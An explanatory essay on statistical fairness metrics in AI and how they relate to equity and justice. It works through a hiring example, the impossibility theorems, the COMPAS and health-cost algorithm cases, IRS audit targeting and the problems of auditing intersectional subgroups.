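# Connecting Statistical Fairness Metrics in AI to Equity and Social Justice

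## Fairness metrics and the wider ideas of justice

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or select people treat them fairly. Much of the field uses fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how groups of people (women and men, say, or Black and white defendants) fare under a system's decisions. Most metrics need three pieces of data about each person: the system's decision, the recorded outcome and the person's group. These data cover very little of equity and social justice, which are older and broader ideas concerned with how people came to be in their circumstances, what a decision does to their lives, how others regard them and who had a say in the rules.

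### One hiring tool, three metrics

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to select from 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. In group A 50 are qualified and in group B 20 are, and for now everyone agrees on what "qualified" means. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, so it selects 45 people from group A and 24 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
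|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| All selected | 45 | 24 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 89% | 67% |
| Unqualified share of those rejected | 82% | 95% |

Write Y = 1 for a qualified applicant, D = 1 for a selected one and G for the group; the vertical bar in the formulas below means "given". Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favorable decision at the same rate:

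P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The tool fails it, selecting 45% of one group and 24% of group B, a ratio of 0.53. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers have since adopted the rule as a general convention. Group B makes up half the applicants but gets only 24 of the 69 places.

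Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, the formula compares the groups' true positive rates (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. When y = 0, it compares their false positive rates (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. The tool meets the criterion exactly, because its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 10% in both groups.

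Predictive parity turns the condition around and starts from the decision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Each side is a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are qualified. The tool fails predictive parity because its PPV is 89% for group A and 67% for group B. A manager who knows these figures has a reason to trust a selected candidate from group A more than one from group B. Predictive parity covers only the people selected. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), which extends the metric beyond yes-or-no decisions, points out that a fuller condition, called sufficiency, also requires rejections to be right equally often across groups. The tool fails on rejections too, but these are more reliable for group B.

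Many systems produce a score and leave someone else to set the cutoff. Calibration is the equivalent of predictive parity for scores. In each group, for example, about 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified. A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once an employer sets a cutoff, because applicants above the cutoff may score mostly just above it in one group and far above it in the other.

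### Why the criteria conflict

It would be natural to send the tool back to its developers and ask for all three criteria at once. For groups like these they cannot deliver. Take a group of n people with base rate p, the share who are qualified. The tool selects n × p × TPR qualified people and n × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones, so the qualified share of everyone selected is

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

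It follows that (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of unqualified people selected for each qualified one, equals (1 − p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. Solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. It holds for the hiring tool: 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 in group A, and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 in group B.

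If the employer instead requires predictive parity at 89% and keeps the true positive rate at 80% for everyone, the last two factors on the right are the same for both groups. The false positive rate must then be proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The tool can select 5 of group A's 50 unqualified applicants (10%) but only 2 of group B's 80 (2.5%), so it no longer satisfies equalized odds. The change also cuts group B's selections from 24 to 18, which lowers the selection ratio from 0.53 to 0.40 and moves the tool further from demographic parity.

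The identity allows both groups to have the same false positive rate in two cases. The first is when their base rates are equal. The second is when the tool never selects an unqualified person, which makes both false positive rates zero whatever the base rates. If the base rates differ and rejections must also be equally reliable for both groups, the tool must make no mistakes at all.

Demographic parity can also conflict with equalized odds. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate. When both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the difference between 45% and 24%. The gap closes only if the base rates match or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it no better than random selection. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility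 of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, using an invented bank where 200 of 2,000 younger mortgage applicants and 2,000 of 6,000 older ones repay on time. A rule that approves 30% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in each group meets both criteria but is of no use to the bank. The employer could instead force parity by selecting 45 people from group B, but only 20 people there are qualified, so at least 25 of those selected would be unqualified.

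*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the matching result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. A short version of the proof uses only averages. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If x is the average score of those with the outcome and z is the average score of those without it, then p × x + (1 − p) × z = p, so z = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). The other two conditions require x and z to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though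 that score doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and his co-authors stress that the theorem applies equally when human judges assign the scores, and that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in several US states see the ratings. The program does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of defendants scored in Broward County, Florida. A positive prediction here counts against the defendant, and a false positive is someone rated risky who was not arrested again within two years. *Machine Bias* reported that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend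 were false positives, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white ones had received a low rating. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that similar shares of each group reoffended among defendants labelled high-risk, so the label meant the same thing for everybody. A rejoinder in a US federal courts publication, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, went further and attributed the charge of bias to faulty statistics. ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe's claim that the shares were similar. According to the tables in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 63% of higher-risk Black defendants and 59% of higher-risk white defendants reoffended.

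Both sides had their numbers roughly right. ProPublica was measuring equalized odds and Northpointe predictive parity. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, a difference that made some imbalance unavoidable but did not determine its size. The factor p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, the Black false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS, at ProPublica's cutoff, flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

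Chouldechova also calculated how unequal false positive rates could affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, then among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants receive more added time on average than white defendants. The difference is the fixed amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and an added year, it is about two and a half months. A tool can have this effect even if it satisfies predictive parity, which is why she insisted that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

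Specialists in educational testing already knew most of this. In the 1960s and 1970s, they had proposed rival definitions of a fair test and shown that the definitions could not all be met at once. But the COMPAS controversy shaped what computer scientists studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that it led many to assume that some formula must be central to judging fairness, and that the only open question was which one. The entry quotes a 2018 objection by Green and Hu, who wrote that to call a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

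### When the criteria can be reconciled

The proofs concern exact equality, which few practitioners ask for. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that when the criteria are relaxed slightly, a large set of models can satisfy supposedly incompatible ones. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise reports tests on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-offs were smaller than the theorems imply. How much these results help practitioners depends on the tolerance they choose and whether they measure gaps as differences or ratios, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one measure over the other. For example, the repaired hiring tool has false positive rates of 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B. An auditor who allows a gap of ten percentage points would pass it on all the conditions of equalized odds and predictive parity together, but one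 who looks at ratios would see that unqualified applicants from group A get through four times as often as those from group B.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) treats base rates as changeable, since people often change what they do in anticipation of a decision. In its model, each person chooses whether to comply with a requirement, such as obtaining a qualification, and complying has a private cost. A person complies when that cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR), where r, the stakes, is how much better off the favorable decision leaves that person. The institution first equalizes the error rates across groups, then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each group complies. Base rates are then equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold.

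A drawback of this approach is that the same decision may carry different consequences for different groups. Suppose complying costs members of one group 1 unit more on average than members of the other, with the same spread. Complying raises a person's chance of selection by the hiring tool from 10% to 80%, a gain of 0.7, so a favorable decision would have to be worth about 1.4 units more (1 divided by 0.7) to the group with the higher costs. In hiring, that could mean a larger signing bonus for the same job. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, which fairly describes many disadvantaged groups. Where the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can be enough, although in some cases only by discouraging people from complying. The approach also works only for conduct that can still change, so it can't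 help with a criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

Equalizing the base rates in a dataset is much easier than equalizing them in the world, but it can mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. Conventional measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in the applicant's apparent group.

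Base rates also change on their own. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that selection rates and predictive values then change too, even when a system's error rates stay the same. If 40 of group B's 100 applicants are qualified next year, the unchanged hiring tool will select 38 of the 100, and its selection ratio will rise from 0.53 to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold.

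*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recovers the older theorems in one framework, showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of independence (demographic parity for scores), separation (equalized odds for scores) and sufficiency. It also proves a broader result, that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity across the two groups. Two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ, and whenever they differ, some other quantity has a different average in each group. The theorem relies on a demanding standard of certification, since many of the remaining differences would trouble no one, but it weakens the hope of settling the argument by adding another metric. The paper also shows that approximate fairness remains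 possible, with a loss of predictive power that grows with the difference in base rates.

Somebody therefore has to decide which disparity to accept and how much of it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes that decision as a social judgment about which harm is more significant. Error rates cannot settle this judgment, so whoever makes it has to look to the ideas of justice that the metrics were meant to serve.

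### What the metrics leave out

Equity means adjusting treatment, or the distribution of benefits, to people's different needs and starting points rather than treating everyone identically. For the hiring tool, this raises the question of why 50 applicants are qualified in one group and 20 in the other. Perhaps the schools near group B do not teach the relevant course, or the usual route into the job is an unpaid internship. All three metrics are calculated the same way whatever the explanation, because their formulas treat the base rate as fixed. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the way out of the conflict between metrics is to reduce the disparities that feed into a decision and the harm that follows from it.

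Distributive justice concerns who should receive which benefits and burdens. *Distributive Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that theories differ over what should be distributed, to whom, and on what basis, such as equality, the largest total, individual characteristics or free exchange. Choosing a fairness metric means accepting particular answers to these questions. Demographic parity, for instance, distributes selections to groups at equal rates. It does not measure how much a selection matters to the person concerned. Of the four qualified applicants from group B whom the tool rejects, one may have two other offers and another may be about to lose her home. Demographic parity counts these two rejections equally, which leaves open whether the employer should.

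The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that what a person is due depends on how others fare in some cases but not in others. An applicant whose file the tool misread has a complaint even if the tool misreads files equally often in both groups, and equalizing the error rates would not resolve her complaint.

Recognition means being treated as a person, or a group, of equal social standing. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, take their account of it from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. Her standard is "parity of participation": social arrangements should let adults deal with one another as peers. This requires enough material resources and the absence of established norms that "systematically depreciate some categories of people". Fraser's example of someone who has the resources but still faces such norms is a Black Wall Street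 banker who cannot get a taxi. Similarly, if the hiring tool scored video interviews and marked down an accent common in group B, its selection rates and error rates could still be equal across groups if other features made up the difference. Those equal rates would leave open whether the tool treats speakers with that accent as the equals of everyone else.

Representation has two easily confused meanings: presence, which is a group's share of the people hired or of the data, and portrayal, which is how a system depicts the group to others. Portrayal matters more as employers adopt systems that generate text and images. For example, an image generator asked for a "professional" for a firm's recruitment page may never show some groups. Engelmann and Susser count such omissions as a harm, along with demeaning depictions and erasure in which a group appears only in the dress and symbols of a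 dominant one. They add that accuracy is not enough, since an accurate picture of a male-dominated profession can help keep it that way.

Inclusion means being able to take part in an institution and having some say in its terms, beyond admission alone. *Equity Bias* (2026) argues that technical teams usually choose between demographic parity and equalized odds without democratic input, and that work on fairness metrics tends to leave out the communities concerned. In the hiring example, much depends on how "qualified" is defined, so it matters who chose the definition and whether anyone from group B took part.

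An employer who took these questions seriously might still want numbers, at least to find out whether anything was improving. One problem is therefore whether a different target, different groups, another formula or the involvement of other people could make the metric measure more of equity or recognition. The other is what happens to the value once a metric has been built to express it. On Engelmann and Susser's reading, a decision procedure cannot establish Fraser's parity of participation, because people have to work out in public argument whether they have achieved it. If that is true of the other values as well, a metric built to express one of them might inform the argument, or it might replace the value with a calculation.

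## Choosing what is predicted and which groups are compared

Every figure for the hiring tool depended on a record of who was qualified. Nobody can observe qualification directly, so the employer has to use a substitute, such as a test score, a manager's rating or a previous salary, and each would count different people as qualified. The employer must also decide which groups to compare. If either decision is bad, a tool can score perfectly on a fairness metric and still be unjust.

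### From an idea to a number

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow a framework called measurement modeling from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is an idea people cannot observe directly, such as need, teacher effectiveness or the risk that someone will reoffend. An operationalization is the rule that ties the construct to things people can record, and measurements are the values it produces. The rule always contains assumptions. Even with height, which is easy to observe, someone has to decide whether shoes count, and sitting height may matter more than standing height for a wheelchair user.

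Measurements also contain error. In the simplest model,

measured value = true value + error

Taking more measurements brings the average closer to the truth if the errors average out to zero, but it does not help if the measurements for one group tend to be too high or too low. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more.

Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up each claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the day the claim began. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found the flaw in this rule by recalculating the same person's income from a different start date.

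That check tests whether a measure is reliable, giving the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach add seven tests of validity, which is whether a measure measures the right thing. Several of their examples come from value-added models, which rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | A New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
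| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income at least separates a chief executive from a barista |
| Content validity | Does the rule cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
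| Discriminant validity | Do the results follow some other construct too closely? | Predictions of patients' needs followed race |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related facts from outside the model? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support well-founded claims about the construct? | Income mostly reproduces the link between social status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes |
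| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the results? | Teachers taught to the test once scores affected their jobs |

Passing one test may be only weak evidence that a measure is valid. Two tools that both use arrests to stand for crime will tend to agree, which looks like convergent validity, but both make the same mistake. The last test is unusual because it considers a measure's consequences, and an accurate measure might still do harm. Jacobs and Wallach follow the educational researcher Samuel Messick, who argued that consequences belong in the assessment because a measure changes how people understand the thing it measures. If a teacher's job depends on test scores, "good teaching" may come to mean raising them.

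### Perfect parity on the wrong target

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer that uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. If earlier employers paid women or Black workers less for the same work, past salary understates those workers' quality.

Suppose the hiring tool's record of who is qualified came from past salaries. All 50 capable applicants in group A earned enough to be recorded as qualified. Group B had 40 capable applicants, but earlier employers underpaid half of them, so only 20 were recorded as qualified. As before, the tool selects 80% of the people recorded as qualified and 10% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds when measured against the record. But it selects 40 of the 50 capable applicants from group A and only 18 of the 40 from group B (16 who were recorded as qualified and 2 who were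 not). Measured against ability, the true positive rates are 80% and 45%.

Let c be the share of a group's capable people whom the record counts as qualified. If the tool has no other way to recognize ability, then

actual TPR = c × recorded TPR + (1 − c) × recorded FPR

Here c is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B. An auditor who has only the salary record cannot calculate c, so they cannot detect this difference from the metric. Equalizing the recorded rates would not help, because they are already equal.

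The COMPAS dispute had the same weakness, because both sides compared the ratings with records of new arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, equal rearrest rates do not mean equal rates of crime, and neither side's figures could show how well the program predicted offending.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a badly chosen prediction target. It examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were scoring about 200 million people a year at the time. The study used risk scores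 and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure.

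The algorithm did not use race and was fair by one common standard. Its developers trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust within health care. Under those conditions, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' needs.

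To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | That group's share of all patients' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
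| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the prediction target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group without any fairness constraint. The new group accounted for less spending, so choosing the target also meant deciding whether the program's main purpose was to save money.

A more widely quoted result, that the Black share would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers started with the original ranking and repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is not available when an algorithm makes its predictions, so the result measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better target would achieve.

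Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about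 3% of the data. An auditor could therefore run this kind of check before anyone builds a full system.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary validity tests would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that cost fails on discriminant and predictive validity. The two sources seem to test cost against different constructs. Cost is a good measure of the care people use but a poor measure of the care they need, so the tests help only if someone has first stated which of these the program should serve.

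Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because they appear in a patient's record only after someone has diagnosed them, which again depends on access to care. Health systems also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the program, and the new target left that assumption in place.

### Tax audits and vertical equity

Most fairness metrics express horizontal equity, which means treating like people alike. Public finance also uses vertical equity, which means treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) applies vertical equity to tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes of nearly $1 million. Yet random audits showed that underreporting became more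 common as income rose and that the highest earners underreported by the largest amounts.

The researchers used about 71,900 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audits would have been less representative because they cover only returns the IRS had some reason to suspect. The researchers ranked the taxpayers with several models and simulated audits of the top 0.644%, or about 1.1 million returns a year. They counted someone as having underreported if the amount exceeded $200.

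| Model and what it predicted | Tax recovered | Audits finding no substantial underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Older linear method: whether tax was underreported | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest: whether tax was underreported | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| The same, with equalized odds across income groups | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| The same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
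| Random forest: the amount underreported | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns than the linear method. It was usually right when predicting whether people had underreported, but it did not select anyone in the top 20% of incomes. A model that ranks people by probability would put a taxpayer with a 90% chance of owing another $1,000 above a richer one with a 40% chance of owing another $50,000. Ranking by expected amount would reverse the order, because the richer taxpayer's expected amount is $20,000 and the other's is $900.

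Equalized odds across income groups, a conventional fairness constraint, shifted some audits toward higher earners, but it still neglected the highest earners and lost most of the revenue. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises lost much less revenue, but the model then audited everyone above the bottom 30% of incomes at the same rate. Predicting the amount of underreporting shifted audits toward high earners and more than tripled the revenue. The resulting pattern was close to what perfect knowledge of underreporting would produce.

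With the better prediction target, the number of people audited without a substantial underpayment being found rose from about 39,000 to about 262,000 a year, out of 1.1 million audits. The improvement also depended on the agency's budget. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, partly because the IRS handles many low-income cases by letter and treats a missing reply as an admission. When Black and colleagues set a budget of $125 million and sought the highest return on each dollar, every model selected almost only low earners for audit. A better target could not secure vertical equity while the agency judged audits by return on investment.

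Someone also has to decide how to measure vertical equity. Black and colleagues tried two measures, one based on whether audit rates rise with income and the other on how closely audits match those that would be selected with perfect knowledge. They acknowledge that neither rests on a full analysis of people's welfare, which would have to include the effect of an audit on a family that needs its refund for rent. The data used to approximate perfect knowledge also come from random audits, which miss some evasion by high earners.

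### Passing on race and sex but failing in combination

The result of an audit can depend on whether the auditor examines characteristics such as race and sex one at a time or in combination. Suppose a tool screens 100 people, with 25 in each combination of race and sex. The table shows how many pass.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| White | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
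| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

A tool can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. If it accepts every Black man and every white woman, and the four groups are the same size, then half of Black people, half of white people, half of women and half of men pass. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) uses a similar example. Kearns and colleagues had earlier named the problem "fairness gerrymandering".

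Real cases are less extreme. Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether US law students will pass the bar exam. Among those who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, which suggests that women had the advantage. But the rate was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%), and it was highest for Black men (6.5%).

Ghosh and colleagues summarize such results by dividing the lowest subgroup rate by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The bar exam model scores about 0.04 because its rate for Asian women is only 0.24%. The ratio highlights the largest disparity, but it depends on only two subgroups, which may be the ones with the fewest people and the least reliable rates.

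### When groups become too small to judge

The number of subgroups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) consider an audit in Europe with three yes-or-no characteristics, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, without including age. With 100,000 people spread evenly across them, each subgroup would have about 39. If a fifth of those people were qualified, an auditor would have to estimate each subgroup's true positive rate from about eight people.

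Chance alone can produce large gaps when a group is small. Suppose a tool gives every person a 30% chance of selection. In a group of ten, it will select two or fewer people about 38% of the time, which would put the group below four-fifths of the general rate. In a group of 1,000, a shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed threshold can also overlook smaller disparities in large groups, where the evidence is strong.

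In response, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and set a limit on the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this gives the least protection to the smallest groups. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the tool is wrong about every member. The formula can also discourage data collection. If a group makes up 1% of a sample, a gap of 0.7 counts as 0.007 and passes. If the auditor gathers more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the same gap counts as 0.14 and fails, though the tool has not changed.

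*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that takes account of group size. The test finds a disparity only if the data would be surprising without one. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected, both inside and outside the group. If each of these four counts is at least 30, the procedure uses a Wald test, which divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. At the usual 5% level, the test reports a disparity when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

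If any count is under 30, the procedure uses a Bayesian test. The test starts by treating all possible combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the data. It draws thousands of combinations from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the gap counts as a disparity.

The original hiring tool needs the Bayesian test because it selected only 24 people from group B. With 45 of 100 selected from group A and 24 of 100 from group B, the plausible gaps run from about 8 to 33 percentage points, so the test finds a disparity. If the tool had selected 9 of 20 and 5 of 20, nearly the same rates, the range would run from about 9 points in group B's favor to 45 points against it, and the test could not show whether the tool disadvantages group B.

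Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect a disadvantage, whatever the tool decides. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a tool rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 50% overall, it must reject 9 of the ten. If it rejects 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the tool rejects everyone in it. They call the 9 rejections in the 50% case the minimum for a "legitimate discrimination complaint". That goes too far, because the calculation covers only what selection rates can prove, and an individual's complaint can rest on other evidence.

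A test that finds no disparity has not shown that a tool is fair, so a great deal depends on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two tests that require a minimum level of performance for every group. For a group of n people on whom a tool has accuracy m, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

An "optimist" presumes that the tool is fair and uses the upper figure, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and uses the lower one. If accuracy is 80% in a group of 25 people, the optimist can accept the tool as fair under any standard up to 93%, but the pessimist only under standards up to 67%. With 2,500 people, these limits are 81% and 79%.

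The optimist's rule could reward a company for knowing little about small groups. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both figures tended to rise as they added data, because the models improved. But more data does not improve a finished system, so a company auditing one has a better reason to collect evidence under the pessimist's rule. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If all 2,592 subgroups were large enough to test and the tool were perfectly fair, a 5% error rate for each test would still produce about 130 of them.

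### What a group label stands for

Some critics think that adding subgroups misunderstands intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in work on how racism and sexism combine in Black women's lives. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, describe it as a framework for studying interlocking systems of power and acting against the inequality they produce. They reviewed 30 AI papers that cite intersectional scholarship and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced the idea to optimizing metrics over demographic subgroups. The papers tended to leave out social context, and those that mentioned power mostly examined it within the process of building AI. The sample was small, and only one person reviewed some of the papers. But one would expect researchers who cite the theory to engage with it more than most.

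The table of Black and white applicants illustrates the objection. A subgroup metric counts the exclusion of white men and of Black women as equal failures, because both groups have a selection rate of zero. Someone concerned with power would ask what other barriers each group faces, who set the job requirements and who benefits from them. Adding more subgroups would not reveal whether, for example, the tool penalizes gaps in employment, which Black women in the area have more of because childcare is scarce and the nearest employers are far away.

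Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup metrics outright, and the example gives a reason to keep them, because an audit of race and sex separately would have found nothing wrong. Subgroup metrics can detect a pattern, but explaining it requires other kinds of evidence, and the remedy may have little to do with the model.

Group labels are also measurements. Jacobs and Wallach argue that race and gender are contested constructs whose meanings vary between cultures and over time. They prefer people to report their own identities and warn against inferring them from other data. Self-reports still need rules for assigning people to groups. In the health study, a patient who identified as both Black and white counted as Black, while one who identified as both white and Hispanic did not count as white. A form that accepts only "male" or "female" leaves some people out of the data altogether,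 so no metric computed later can account for them.

What the label stands for matters most when researchers test how a system would have treated the same person in another group. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) describe a standard for this, counterfactual fairness. An algorithm meets it if its output for a person would stay the same had that person belonged to a different religion, for example. To check this, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and trace the effects of the change. They can also run experiments like the audit studies of hiring, for instance with two patient profiles that differ only in the name. Kusner and Loftus caution that these experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

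A more basic objection holds that race and sex are social positions. On this view, being Black in the United States consists partly in where one's family could live, which schools were nearby and how employers and police respond, so it cannot change while all of these stay the same. Suppose a tool rejects an applicant from group B whose school did not teach the relevant course, and we ask whether it would have selected her had she belonged to group A. If she keeps the same school record, little more than her group label changes. If she also gets group A's schools and connections, the question is about someone with a different life. "The same person in another group" may therefore have no definite meaning until somebody decides which facts belong to the group and which to the person, a decision that cannot be derived from data.

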